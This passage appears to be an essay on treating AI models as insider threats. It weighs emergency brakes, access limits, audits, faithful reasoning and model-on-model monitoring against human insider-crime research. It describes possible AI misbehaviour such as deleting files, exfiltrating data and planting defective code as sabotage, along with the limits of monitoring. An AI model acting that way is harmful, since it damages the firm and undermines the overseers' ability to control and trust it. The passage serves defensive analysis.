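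Most of this is established practice for guarding against insiders, and the engineering firm already does some of it. The emergency brake is worth having for a model that is deleting files or sending out data. It helps much less against sabotage, because a defective program the model wrote keeps running after the model stops. The firm would also need a list of everything the model had worked on, so that it could recall or recheck that work.

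Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but concedes that this isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make those explanations consistently faithful. Nadella thinks using models to monitor other models can help, but may leave a company with one system it doesn't understand watching another.

A critic could object that comparing a model to a human insider assumes motives the model may not have. Cummings and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 23 banking incidents, in which 81 percent of the insiders acted for money and 23 percent for revenge. Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that 92 percent of computer sabotage cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. A model earns no salary, and describing it as a disloyal employee could lead a company to look for grievances instead of faults.

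Nadella puts models in this category "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Research on human insiders supports treating access as the danger, whatever the motive. Bunn and Sagan criticise the International Atomic Energy Agency for defining insiders as people who act with malice, because that definition excludes some people who did serious harm for other reasons. A worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, for example, allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security was poor, in the hope of a reward.

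Only some parts of an insider programme are worth copying for AI models. Employers try to prevent insider crime by screening job applicants, treating staff fairly and dealing with bullying managers, but these measures won't make a compromised model less hostile. Limits on access, surprise audits and independent tests don't depend on why somebody might do harm, so a firm can apply them to a model without first deciding whether it has motives.
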